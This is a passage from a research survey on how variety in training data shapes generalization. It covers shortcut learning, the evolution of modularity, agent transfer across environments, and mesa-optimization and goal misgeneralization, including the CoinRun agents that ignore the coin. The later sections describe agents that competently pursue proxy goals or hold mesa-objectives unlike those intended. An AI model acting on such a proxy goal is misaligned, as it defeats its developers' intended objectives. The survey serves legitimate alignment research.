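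*Subsampling* instead removes ordinary cases until the groups are the same size. In the example with blurred photographs, this leaves 100 counterexamples and 100 ordinary cases. The shortcut's total is still 105, but the rule's total drops to 40 + 4 = 44 because most of the blurred photographs are gone. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network trained on a balanced subset with 3.4% of CelebA got 15.1% of its worst group wrong, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on the full dataset.

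Throwing away data isn't always the better choice. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the related problem of rare classes. They retrained only the last layer of a network, which often has too few weights to fit every example. If the rare class makes up a fraction p of the data and there are δ weights per example, the weight that equalizes the two classes' error rates is

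(1 − p)/p + ((1 − p)/p − 1) × δ/(2p − δ).

With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight of 4 is too small and the right one is 7. With the corrected weight, reweighting did better than subsampling, which left too little data. But the formula works only when δ is less than 2p. Beyond that, no weight is large enough to equalize the errors. The results of Stromberg and colleagues are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues because they concern models with different amounts of spare capacity. That may also be why the research reviewed in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) found reweighting and subsampling about equally good on common benchmarks.

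Retraining the last layer on balanced data can also reduce reliance on a shortcut. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tasks, it raised the ratio of the rule's weights to the shortcut's from 1.6 to 57. But the earlier layers must already have learned the rule, because the last layer can use only the information they pass on. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that shortcut learning is spread throughout image networks, with early layers mostly picking up the shortcut and later ones mostly losing the core feature.

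Balancing requires knowing which examples are counterexamples. Several methods try to find them automatically by stopping a first network's training early and treating its mistakes as counterexamples. This works when the network learns the shortcut well before the rule. Qiu and colleagues showed that it fails when the shortcut and the rule are similarly hard to learn, because the network learns them together. On two harder datasets, accuracy on the worst group was only 42% and 53% after the researchers gave the suspected counterexamples more weight.

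Bayat and colleagues look for memorization instead. They train two networks on different halves of the data and test each on the half it hasn't seen, where memorizing exceptions doesn't help. They then use the mistakes to decide which examples to emphasize when training the final network. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 54.3% to 89.9% without group labels. On a collection of online comments, accuracy on the worst group rose only from 67.2% to 68.1%. Fazla and Hashemi choose which examples to keep by scoring the difficulty of the shortcut and of the rule separately. Training on the 10% they selected from a set of bird photographs improved worst-group accuracy by about 11%.

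All these methods need counterexamples in the data. If every cow stands on grass, there are no cows on sand to reweight, and a network that relies on the background makes no mistakes on held-out photographs either.

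## What kind of variety teaches something general?

In the photos of cows and camels, varying the breed or pose doesn't change the link between animal and background. So what a network can learn depends both on how much the features vary and on which ones vary independently of each other.

Some of the clearest experiments on this point come from evolutionary biology, where researchers first ran them to explain *modularity*, the division of a system into parts that each do one job and barely affect the others. Living things have many such parts, but simulated evolution toward a constant goal usually produces networks without them, according to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*. Even networks that start out modular soon become less so as they evolve connections that raise fitness.

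### Goals that share their parts

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modularity evolves when goals keep changing but continue to share the same subproblems. They called these *modularly varying goals*. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested the idea on circuits built from NAND gates, which output 0 when both of their inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Each circuit had four inputs, x, y, w and z, and evolved toward goals such as

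G1 = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

G2 = (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z)

G3 = (x XOR y) OR (w EQ z).

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ, and EQ gives 1 when they match. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gave the right output.

Some populations evolved toward G1 throughout. For others, the goal switched every 20 generations in runs of 100,000 generations. The fixed goal produced tangled circuits, while the changing goals produced circuits with one part for x and y, another for w and z, and a third that combined their outputs. A wide range of other switching times gave similar results.

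A switch from G1 to G2 changes the correct output for eight of the 16 inputs, the ones where w and z match. Both goals give 1 for the other eight. Still, after a few thousand generations, populations with changing goals often adapted to a switch within a single generation. They needed only one or two mutations, because only the part for x and y had to change. Populations that had evolved toward G1 alone took about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations to adapt.

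Changing goals can also help a population that starts from scratch. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) found in *Varying environments can speed up evolution* that random populations sometimes reached a goal much sooner when the goal varied along the way. Modularly varying goals gave the largest speedup.

Unrelated goals had no such benefit. When Parter and colleagues switched between randomly chosen goals, populations usually found no circuit that could adapt quickly to both. A few pairs happened to have solutions only a few mutations apart, and populations learned to switch between those solutions. But these populations adapted very poorly to anything new, so they had memorized two goals without gaining any general ability.

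### Goals the population had never met

To test for a general ability, Parter and colleagues replaced one part of a familiar goal with an unfamiliar function, such as AND in place of XOR. They mixed equal numbers of circuits from fixed-goal and changing-goal populations and let them compete. Descendants of the changing-goal circuits took over in about 70% of runs, and in about 75% when the new goal only rearranged familiar parts. On randomly chosen goals, the two groups were equally likely to take over. This moderate advantage applied only to goals that divided into parts in the same way as the earlier ones.

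A second test, on simulated RNA molecules that had to fold into particular shapes, gave weaker results. Molecules that had faced changing goals won 68% of competitions over new combinations of familiar shapes, but they had no significant advantage when one of the shapes was new.

In the circuits, the advantage came partly from better separation between parts. A mutation in one part typically changed about 1% of the gate outputs in other parts, compared with 4% in fixed-goal circuits. One part could therefore change without ruining the rest.

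These circuits generalized only in how readily they could change, and the closest equivalent in a neural network would be needing little further training on a new task. They did not contain a general algorithm, since a circuit for G1 gets half the inputs wrong when the goal becomes G2, until it mutates. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes an alternative closer to in-context learning, in which a single genotype has to produce different patterns of gene activity under different conditions. Modularity evolves because it keeps the patterns from interfering with each other, and no mutation is needed when the conditions change.

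The adaptable circuits usually contained more gates than necessary. When Parter and colleagues kept the goal at G1 and reduced fitness slightly for every gate above ten, the circuits lost most of their adaptability within a few tens of generations. Populations in the simulations of Rago and colleagues also lost their flexibility when an environment lasted too long.

Changing only some parts of a goal does not always increase modularity. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts and parasites evolved against each other, and modularity did not increase under any combination of settings. It also did not increase when only half of the genes in the target mattered to the contest.

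### When changing goals lead to memorization

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) looked for what else is needed. They evolved networks of interacting genes that developed into insect-like patterns with four parts, such as front wings and a tail. Each part had two useful forms, and the full set of targets was eight combinations of these forms. The populations evolved toward only three of the eight targets, in rotation, over 24 million generations. The researchers then started the evolved networks from random gene activity and recorded which patterns they produced.

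| Generations per target | Insects the networks tended to produce |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three new combinations |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

No switching speed produced all eight. Even at a moderate speed, the networks first improved on both familiar and unfamiliar targets, then kept improving on the familiar ones but got worse at the unfamiliar ones.

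A fitness penalty that favored fewer connections between genes solved the problem, letting the networks produce all eight insects after training on only three. A penalty that favored weaker connections helped only a little, as did adding random noise to the targets. The networks generalized perfectly at a penalty strength of 0.22 but learned nothing useful at 0.4.

A simplified calculation, which is not from the study, suggests why the two penalties differ. Suppose that without a penalty, the connection between two traits would settle at r, their correlation across the three targets. Traits within one part always vary together, so r = 1. Traits in different parts should have no connection, but three examples can't split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing, so r is at least ⅓ in size purely by accident. A penalty on the size of a connection c means minimizing

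½(c − r)² + λ|c|,

which gives c = r − λ if r is positive and larger than λ, and zero if it is smaller. With λ = 0.4, the real connection shrinks to 0.6 and the accidental one disappears. A penalty of ½λc² instead gives c = r/(1 + λ), or 0.71 and 0.24. The accidental connection is then still a third as strong as the real one.

The penalty on the number of connections works here because the parts vary independently. If front wings and tails were linked in nature, the same penalty could remove a connection that the organism needs. So Kouvaris and colleagues expect the penalty to be most useful when dependencies between parts are weak or unimportant. In Rago and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the penalty applied to the general response itself.

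### Does gradient descent build reusable parts?

Kouvaris and colleagues build on a mathematical result that gene interactions evolve under selection in the same way that connections change in certain neural networks as they learn. This makes it plausible that modularly varying goals would also work with gradient descent. A project at the 2022 AI Safety Camp research program worked on this question. Its post *Introduction* describes modularly varying goals as the dominant biological theory of what ordinary evolutionary algorithms lack.

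The direct evidence is limited. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent tend to spread their processing across all their hidden units rather than form separate parts. In small informal experiments, networks trained to predict ax + by while a and b kept changing were somewhat less entangled than networks trained on x + y. However, the measure of modularity was crude, and a few runs failed to learn the task.

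One possible reason for the weaker effect is that mutations, unlike gradient updates, are undirected. If adapting takes five particular mutations, a population may wait a long time for all of them, so a design that needs only one has a large advantage. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so it may be able to adapt a tangled solution almost as easily as a modular one. Modules did form in the simple network described earlier whose gates learned faster than its weights, but that network already had a way to switch groups of weights on and off.

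### Surface, rule and combination

Training can vary in at least three respects, and each can favor a different kind of general algorithm.

| What varies | Example | General algorithm it can favor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface detail | The same sums in different fonts or wordings | One that ignores appearance, though it may know only one rule |
| The rule | Different values of a and b in ax + by | One that works out the rule from the input |
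| How parts combine | Familiar operations, such as adding and reversing, in new orders | One that carries out each operation separately and connects them as needed |

Varying surface details removes only the shortcuts that depend on those details. Varying the rule favors in-context learning only when the input reveals which rule applies and there are too many rules to store. If the input doesn't reveal the rule, the most a learner can gain is a starting point from which it relearns quickly, as the circuits did.

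Combinations are powerful because their number grows quickly. Ten operations in chains of four make 10,000 tasks. To extend the earlier calculations with more invented figures, suppose storing a task takes 1 unit of weight, each reusable operation takes 20, and the machinery to connect the operations takes 50. The reusable operations and machinery then take 250 units in total. Memorizing takes more than that once training includes more than 250 tasks, or 2.5% of the possible ones, though training may still not find the reusable solution.

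### Varying what an agent sees

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. The simulated world it acts in, including its rules, is called an environment. In the late 2010s, robotics researchers often trained robots in simulators and hoped the skills would carry over to real machines. To help the skills transfer, they varied the simulator's textures, lighting, object properties and physics during training, a method called *domain randomization*. This combines two kinds of variety, since new textures change only how the world looks, while different friction changes what an action does.

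In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied related questions in language model agents, which act by writing commands and reading the results. They trained a model with 8 billion weights in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. SciWorld simulates a laboratory, ALFWorld a household and WebShop an online store, and Sokoban is an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid.

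Training in one environment mostly made the agents worse in the others, so the practical question was which environment did the least damage. For each training environment, the table gives the average length of the text describing each situation, the average number of steps per attempt (with failures counted as 50), and the average drop in success in the other three environments. The last column gives that drop when the researchers added irrelevant text to half of the training attempts. The drops are calculated from the reported success rates for a starting model that had already practiced on examples from three of the environments.

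| Training environment | Characters per situation | Steps per attempt | Drop elsewhere (points) | Drop with irrelevant text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 | – |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that rich information and demanding planning predict transfer better than realism does. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less damage than training in a realistic household. They also trained longer on Sokoban, until the agent had improved there by as much as the other agents had in their own environments. With both starting models, Sokoban still ranked best among the environments it could be compared with.

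With only four environments, though, many pairs of properties could produce the same ranking. Sokoban and ALFWorld also differ by only two steps per attempt, so the planning measure barely distinguishes them.

The added text is better evidence because it changed one thing at a time. It could be a remark about the color of a wall, or a random shopping page on a monitor in the household. The reward and the right actions stayed the same, so only the surface varied, and this usually helped. The exception was a different starting model, whose success on Sokoban fell slightly when the researchers added text during training in ALFWorld or WebShop. The experiment also doesn't show that the amount of information is what matters, because the added text made situations both longer and more varied.

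### Varying what an agent can do

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, each in one of five environments. On average, the agents improved by about 51 and 41 points respectively in the environment they trained in, but by only 3.3 and 3.4 points in the other four.

Skills transferred well within one environment. The larger agent's success on hard WebShop tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5% after training only on easy ones. Transfer between environments ranged from large gains to large losses, which the average doesn't show. Training the same agent to answer questions with a search engine raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both tasks reward precise searches. Training it instead in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the score to 10.3.

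Xi and colleagues attribute that drop to the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. An agent can come to depend on the list as a shortcut, and training in BabyAI won't correct this because the list is always there. But the smaller agent's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

Training in a second environment did not reliably improve agents' performance in unfamiliar ones. One agent scored 38.3 on WebShop after training in a crafting game, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. The order of training also mattered. Agents trained in BabyAI and then on search scored 10 to 16 points higher in two unfamiliar environments than agents trained in the reverse order. Agents trained on all five environments did well in all of them, but that left no unfamiliar environment to test them in.

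These results fit the distinction Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) draw in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* between more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and environments with different rules. They argue that only new rules, such as different commands or consequences of actions, prepare an agent for unfamiliar environments. Their paper is a position paper without experiments. The BabyAI results show that the choice of environments can matter more than their number.

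A study of programming provides a better-controlled test of number. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, kept the total at 20,000 artificial problems and either took them all from one environment or divided them equally among four. Take a function that doubles a number and adds one. The four environments would ask for:

- the function, given a description and examples such as 3 → 7 and 5 → 11
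- the output, given the function and the input 3
- an input that gives 7, given the function
- an input that breaks a claim about the function, such as −2 for the claim that the output always exceeds the input.

Each of the first three hides a different part of the same relationship between function, input and output, so varying the task is close to varying how parts combine. Models trained on all four did better on mathematics tests, which were not part of the training, than models trained only to write functions or models trained on 25,000 real programming problems. By comparison, adding more data of the same kind, from 25,000 to 81,000 real problems, brought little improvement.

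On programming itself, models given the mixed training were slightly less likely to solve a problem on the first attempt than those trained only to write functions, but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. Sancaktar and colleagues compared the mixture with only one of its four ingredients alone. Another ingredient, predicting outputs, involves working through a calculation step by step, and might account for much of the gain in mathematics without any contribution from variety.

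A single environment can also teach something general if it allows many kinds of activity. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a basic virtual computer on which they could run programs, manage files and download tools. Before training, a model with 4 billion weights scored 46.0% on mathematics without the computer and 32.5% with it. They then trained models on general reading tasks, storing the background material in files so that the models had to look for it. Weaker models went from doing worse with the computer to doing much better with it, and the gains extended to science, mathematics and software engineering. The environment's rules stayed the same, but almost every task required a different combination of the same few operations.

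## Does variety push networks toward internal search for a goal?

An agent that faces unfamiliar rules could consider possible actions, predict where each one leads, and take the one that best achieves some objective. This procedure works almost anywhere. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that varied training favors networks that do this kind of *search* internally. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. The objective that guides its search is its *mesa-objective*, which may differ from the one its engineers intended.

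### The argument, premise by premise

An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its action in each situation. The argument has four premises:

1. The more varied the environment, the more it costs to store a separate policy for every situation.
2. A search procedure is compact and works in every situation, because it finds suitable actions when they are needed.
3. Training favors compact solutions.
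4. Gradient descent can reach a search procedure through a series of small improvements.

Hubinger and colleagues support the first two with a simple model. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each halving of the set of candidate policies counts as one bit. Training supplies P bits in total, and the environment has N situations that each need a completely different policy. Building a network that does x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of the P bits. Training spreads the rest over the N situations, so each situation receives

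(P − f(x))/N + x.

The model divides direct tuning by N but not search, because the network runs a new search each time. It doesn't specify f. The table uses f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, both invented for illustration.

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
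| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With ten situations, search hardly matters. With 200 or more, the best use of training is to put everything into building the search procedure.

A maze illustrates the premise about compactness. A list of turns gets longer as the maze grows, while a program that finds a path through any maze stays the same length. If the pressure toward short programs were strong enough, training on a single long maze could produce a general maze solver, even without variety.

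Search can work without listing complete plans and scoring each one, which would be too slow for most real problems. For example, someone arranging a dinner for ten people first looks for an evening when everyone is free, then for a restaurant. Ignoring all but the tightest constraint gives an easier problem, and solving it narrows the options for the full one. This method produces useful *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, for a wide range of problems.

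Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a city, straight-line distance is a rough guide to travel time whatever the destination, so a network could reuse it for many goals. And search often breaks a problem into smaller ones of the same kind. A traveler who wants to reach the airport by train must first get to the station, and one route-finding procedure can handle both trips if it accepts any destination. A compact network in a varied environment might therefore learn a general-purpose search procedure that takes the goal as an input. This version of the argument makes search look more practical, but it depends just as much on training favoring compact networks.

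### Does training favor short programs?

Gradient descent doesn't minimize program length. A network has a fixed number of weights, and leaving some unused has no benefit. Weight decay did favor the general procedure in modular addition, but the size of the weights is not the same as the length of a program.

Search programs are often short because they leave most of the work to be done when they run. A program that sorts a deck of cards by trying every possible order is only a few lines long, but it would take far too long to finish. A network has to produce its answer with a fixed amount of computation, so it can't use a program that is short but slow.

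One reply is that simple behavior leaves many weights free to take almost any value. More settings of the weights produce that behavior, so gradient descent is more likely to find it. This could favor simple solutions without an explicit penalty on complexity, but it applies to every simple algorithm and gives no special advantage to search.

Another objection is that networks with more weights than they need aren't short of space. This is true of many small experiments, but less so of large language models, which train on far more text than Morris and colleagues estimate they could store. Even so, a shortage of space favors general algorithms of all kinds, not only search. The networks Raventós and colleagues trained on enough tasks came to match ridge regression, which doesn't compare candidates. Some researchers would call this search too, since its formula finds the estimate with the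 lowest penalized error. That broad definition makes the argument easier to defend, but the argument then implies much less about agents that plan.

### Could a large set of heuristics do as well?

The simple model assumes that every situation needs a different policy. If 1,000 situations need only ten distinct policies, N is effectively ten, and search adds almost nothing. Tic-tac-toe has thousands of positions, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. The language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied also relied mostly on rules of thumb for arithmetic.

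Heuristics are less useful when a situation is new and mistakes have serious consequences. An agent acting in the real world will often face problems its training didn't cover. The case for search is therefore strongest when situations share a common structure, such as the rules of chess, but the right action depends on details that rarely repeat.

### How far can a network search in one pass?

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of output, so a 50-layer network has at most 50 successive stages of computation. Looking four moves ahead in a game with 30 options per move means considering 810,000 positions. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated that limited computation could hinder search. They expected a penalty on running time to favor heuristics worked out during training, and they expected memory to favor search by giving a network more time.

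Some searches, however, need few layers. To check whether two points in a graph (a set of points joined by links) are connected, a transformer could follow one link per layer, but it needs fewer layers if it joins paths that earlier layers found. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve every graph in which connected points are at most 3^L links apart. If its weights aren't negative, it can't solve every graph with longer distances. Trained networks reached the predicted limits of 9 links with two layers and 27 with three. In principle, ten layers would be enough for 59,049 links.

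This works because the network can keep track of every point at once. The objection about successive steps still applies to problems with too many possibilities to represent at once, such as chess.

Ye and colleagues also tested how the training data affects whether a network learns to search. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. They almost always failed on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, even though no path in those graphs is longer than nine links. The networks had learned the shortcut of treating points with many links as connected.

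The failure came from training graphs that were too hard for the network. When two connected points are too far apart for the network to trace the path between them, the algorithm gives the wrong answer and the shortcut may give the right one, so gradient descent strengthens the shortcut. Graphs with separate parts weaken the shortcut, because it wrongly treats those parts as connected. After Ye and colleagues removed the graphs whose paths were too long to trace, the same kind of transformer learned to handle the chains.

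Removing too many of the longer distances from training also hurt performance. One-layer networks, which can handle distances of up to three links, did best overall when the training graphs had distances of up to three. Those trained on distances of up to two failed on longer ones. Greater variety therefore favored the algorithm only when the network could handle the added cases, a condition missing from the simple model of Hubinger and colleagues.

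In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers to name the next point on a path from a starting point to a goal in a given graph. Ordinary random graphs rarely require looking more than two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did poorly when it had to look further. A network trained on graphs that required looking each number of steps ahead equally often, and that offered no useful shortcuts, was nearly perfect on all three kinds of test graph.

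Saparov and colleagues found a procedure inside the successful network that merges paths, and it accounted for almost all the examples they analyzed. Because the goal is part of the input, the same procedure can search for any point in the graph, which makes it a narrow version of general-purpose search. But fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and adding weights did not clearly help. A network may therefore fail to learn a search procedure even when the training data favors it and the network is large enough to implement it.

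### Planning in Sokoban

The best evidence of search in a trained agent comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play it by reinforcement learning, without giving them a planning procedure or a model of the game. Their main network has three layers that run three times before every move, and it keeps a memory between moves. When the researchers made it wait before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which would be expected if it used the time to plan.

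In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network by training simple classifiers to predict, from its internal activity, where the agent would walk and which way it would push each box. The plans became more accurate as the agent spent extra time waiting. The researchers then edited the activity to represent a longer route to the boxes. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took that route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size.

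Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Parts of the network's memory act as maps of the board. Each direction has one or more maps, with high values on the squares where a box will move that way. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another path take over. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

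Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent has a mesa-objective, which would make it an existing example of what Hubinger and colleagues predicted. The objective differs slightly from the training reward. Training penalized every step, but the values on the maps don't reflect the length of a path. The agent usually prefers short paths only because they connect to a target sooner.

This is good evidence that gradient descent can produce a search procedure, which was in doubt because a partly formed one might be useless. It's weaker evidence for general-purpose search, since the procedure is built around boxes, walls and targets and has a limited range. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the agent solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones.

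### When heuristics overrule search

Finding search inside a network doesn't show that search determines the network's behavior. Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends that analysis to longer plans and alternative moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

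Sandmann and colleagues checked which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. The network still represented the later moves of the winning line, so its look-ahead was working. But 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When the researchers altered its activity to weaken its bias toward safe play, it solved 72% of the puzzles.

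Search and heuristics can thus coexist, and the heuristics sometimes prevail. Leela is also a favorable case for finding look-ahead, because its network was trained to predict the moves chosen by a separate search program.

### Has anyone tested variety directly?

None of these studies varied the number of environments an agent trained in and then measured how much it searched internally. Guez and colleagues came close by training agents on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 Sokoban levels, but they measured only performance. With 10,000 training levels, the main network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller network with one layer that ran once per move. The larger network may have generalized better because its extra layers and repeated computation helped it plan, or because it had more weights. Bush and colleagues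 leave the effect of the training environment on planning to future work.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) reports that the variety of training mazes affected generalization more than the choice of network did. However, one network trained only on mazes without loops handled loops better than the other networks did. This evidence again comes from the networks' performance.

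The two graph experiments did examine the networks' internals, but they varied the difficulty and structure of the training graphs, and the networks weren't agents. They support the idea that training data can affect whether a network learns to search or learns a shortcut. No one has yet tested whether training an agent in more environments makes it more likely to search.

### Reasoning in text

A language model that reasons in text before answering can perform many more computational steps in sequence. Each new token, usually a word or part of a word, requires another pass through all the layers, and later passes can use the tokens already written. A model with 50 layers that writes 2,000 tokens can run up to 100,000 layers in sequence. Saparov and colleagues cite a proof that transformers that write intermediate text can simulate any Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer.

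This mostly answers the objection about successive steps, but a model still has to learn how to use them. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to search a graph one step at a time, backtracking at dead ends. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. These networks were trained from scratch on graphs alone, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of large language models. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned, mainly through reinforcement learning, to correct its own reasoning.

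Text also reduces how much the weights need to store for search, because a model can propose a step, judge the result and try something else, using the text to keep track of what it has already tried. But if training also penalizes long answers, ready-made heuristics regain some of their advantage, for the same reason Hubinger and colleagues gave about running time.

A model that searches in text may be working toward a goal from its instructions, with no lasting objective in its weights. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize a goal.

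## Does variety in training teach an agent the intended goal?

An agent can behave as if it had a goal even if it doesn't search for plans internally. A *proxy goal* is one that earns nearly the same reward in training as the intended goal but leads to different behavior elsewhere. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. DeepMind (2022) distinguishes this from exploiting a badly chosen reward because it can happen even when the reward is correct.

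### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the far right, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Training agents with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels made them much better at pursuing it, and higher percentages helped further.

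Counting collected coins understates the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that couldn't see the coin still got it 55.5% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a normally trained agent. Even that small difference might come from the normally trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

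The original training levels were varied enough that an agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. But this variety only selected for skill at moving through levels. An agent that ran right and an agent that went for the coin earned the same 10 points in every level they completed, so training on a million more such levels would not have favored one goal over the other.

Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, may even require varied training levels. Langosco and colleagues point out that agents trained with too little variety tend to memorize moves and then fail at everything when the level changes.

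*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, but in some other situation the best policies for one are very bad for the other. Training that guarantees only competence and top performance in the training situations may then produce an agent with the wrong goal. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

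Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from ordinary failure by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: it was heading for some goal, or it was following a fixed rule with no goal. An agent shows goal misgeneralization only if its reward is low and the goal explanation fits its path better. In a small grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward has to be.

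### Which goal an agent learns when training can't decide

If two goals earn the same reward, the agent tends to learn the easier one, but it's hard to predict which one is easier. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found a tendency to follow shape over color in mazes with other objects.

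A proxy goal can also be a step toward the intended one. In another maze, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. One likely reason is that agents picked up keys more often than they opened chests in training, which made keys an easier goal to learn.

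Different parts of one system can even learn different proxies. The CoinRun agents trained with a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward. The critic gave high estimates at the wall where levels end, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place the critic rated highest. An abstract published by MATS, a research program, describes a maze-solving network that pursues several goals depending on context. It may therefore be misleading to say that an agent has a single goal.

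Brown and Young tested whether agents have consistent preferences between objects they never had to choose between in training. They trained 108 agents in one or two stages, each rewarding a single object such as a red cross, then offered them 276 different pairs of objects. They gave each object a score, so that

probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the favored object in 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents also still valued features of their first goal after a second stage of training on a different goal.

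Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until the goal's value is high enough. The table shows an example with invented numbers, in which the goal's value must reach 2, the agent learns all features equally fast, and training rewards a red cross and then a red diamond.

| | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross | Red diamond |
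| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After stage 1 (red cross) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After stage 2 (red diamond) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The agent ends up preferring its old goal to its current one. The second stage contained no crosses, so it could not correct this preference. The order of the stages had a fairly small effect overall, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. The study used one type of network and trained only one agent for each sequence of goals.

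### How many levels have to separate the goals?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned the CoinRun result into a theory. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than a chosen amount C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. Return is the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. Distinguishing levels are the reinforcement learning version of distinguishing cases.

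Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training stops when the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. The paper proves that if α is at most ε, some policy meets this standard but pursues the proxy in every level, both during training and afterward. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is 1% and ε is 2%, training could end with this policy. If 90% of the levels it later faces are distinguishing, and it loses more than C = 0.5 in each of those, its average return will be more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 below the best possible.

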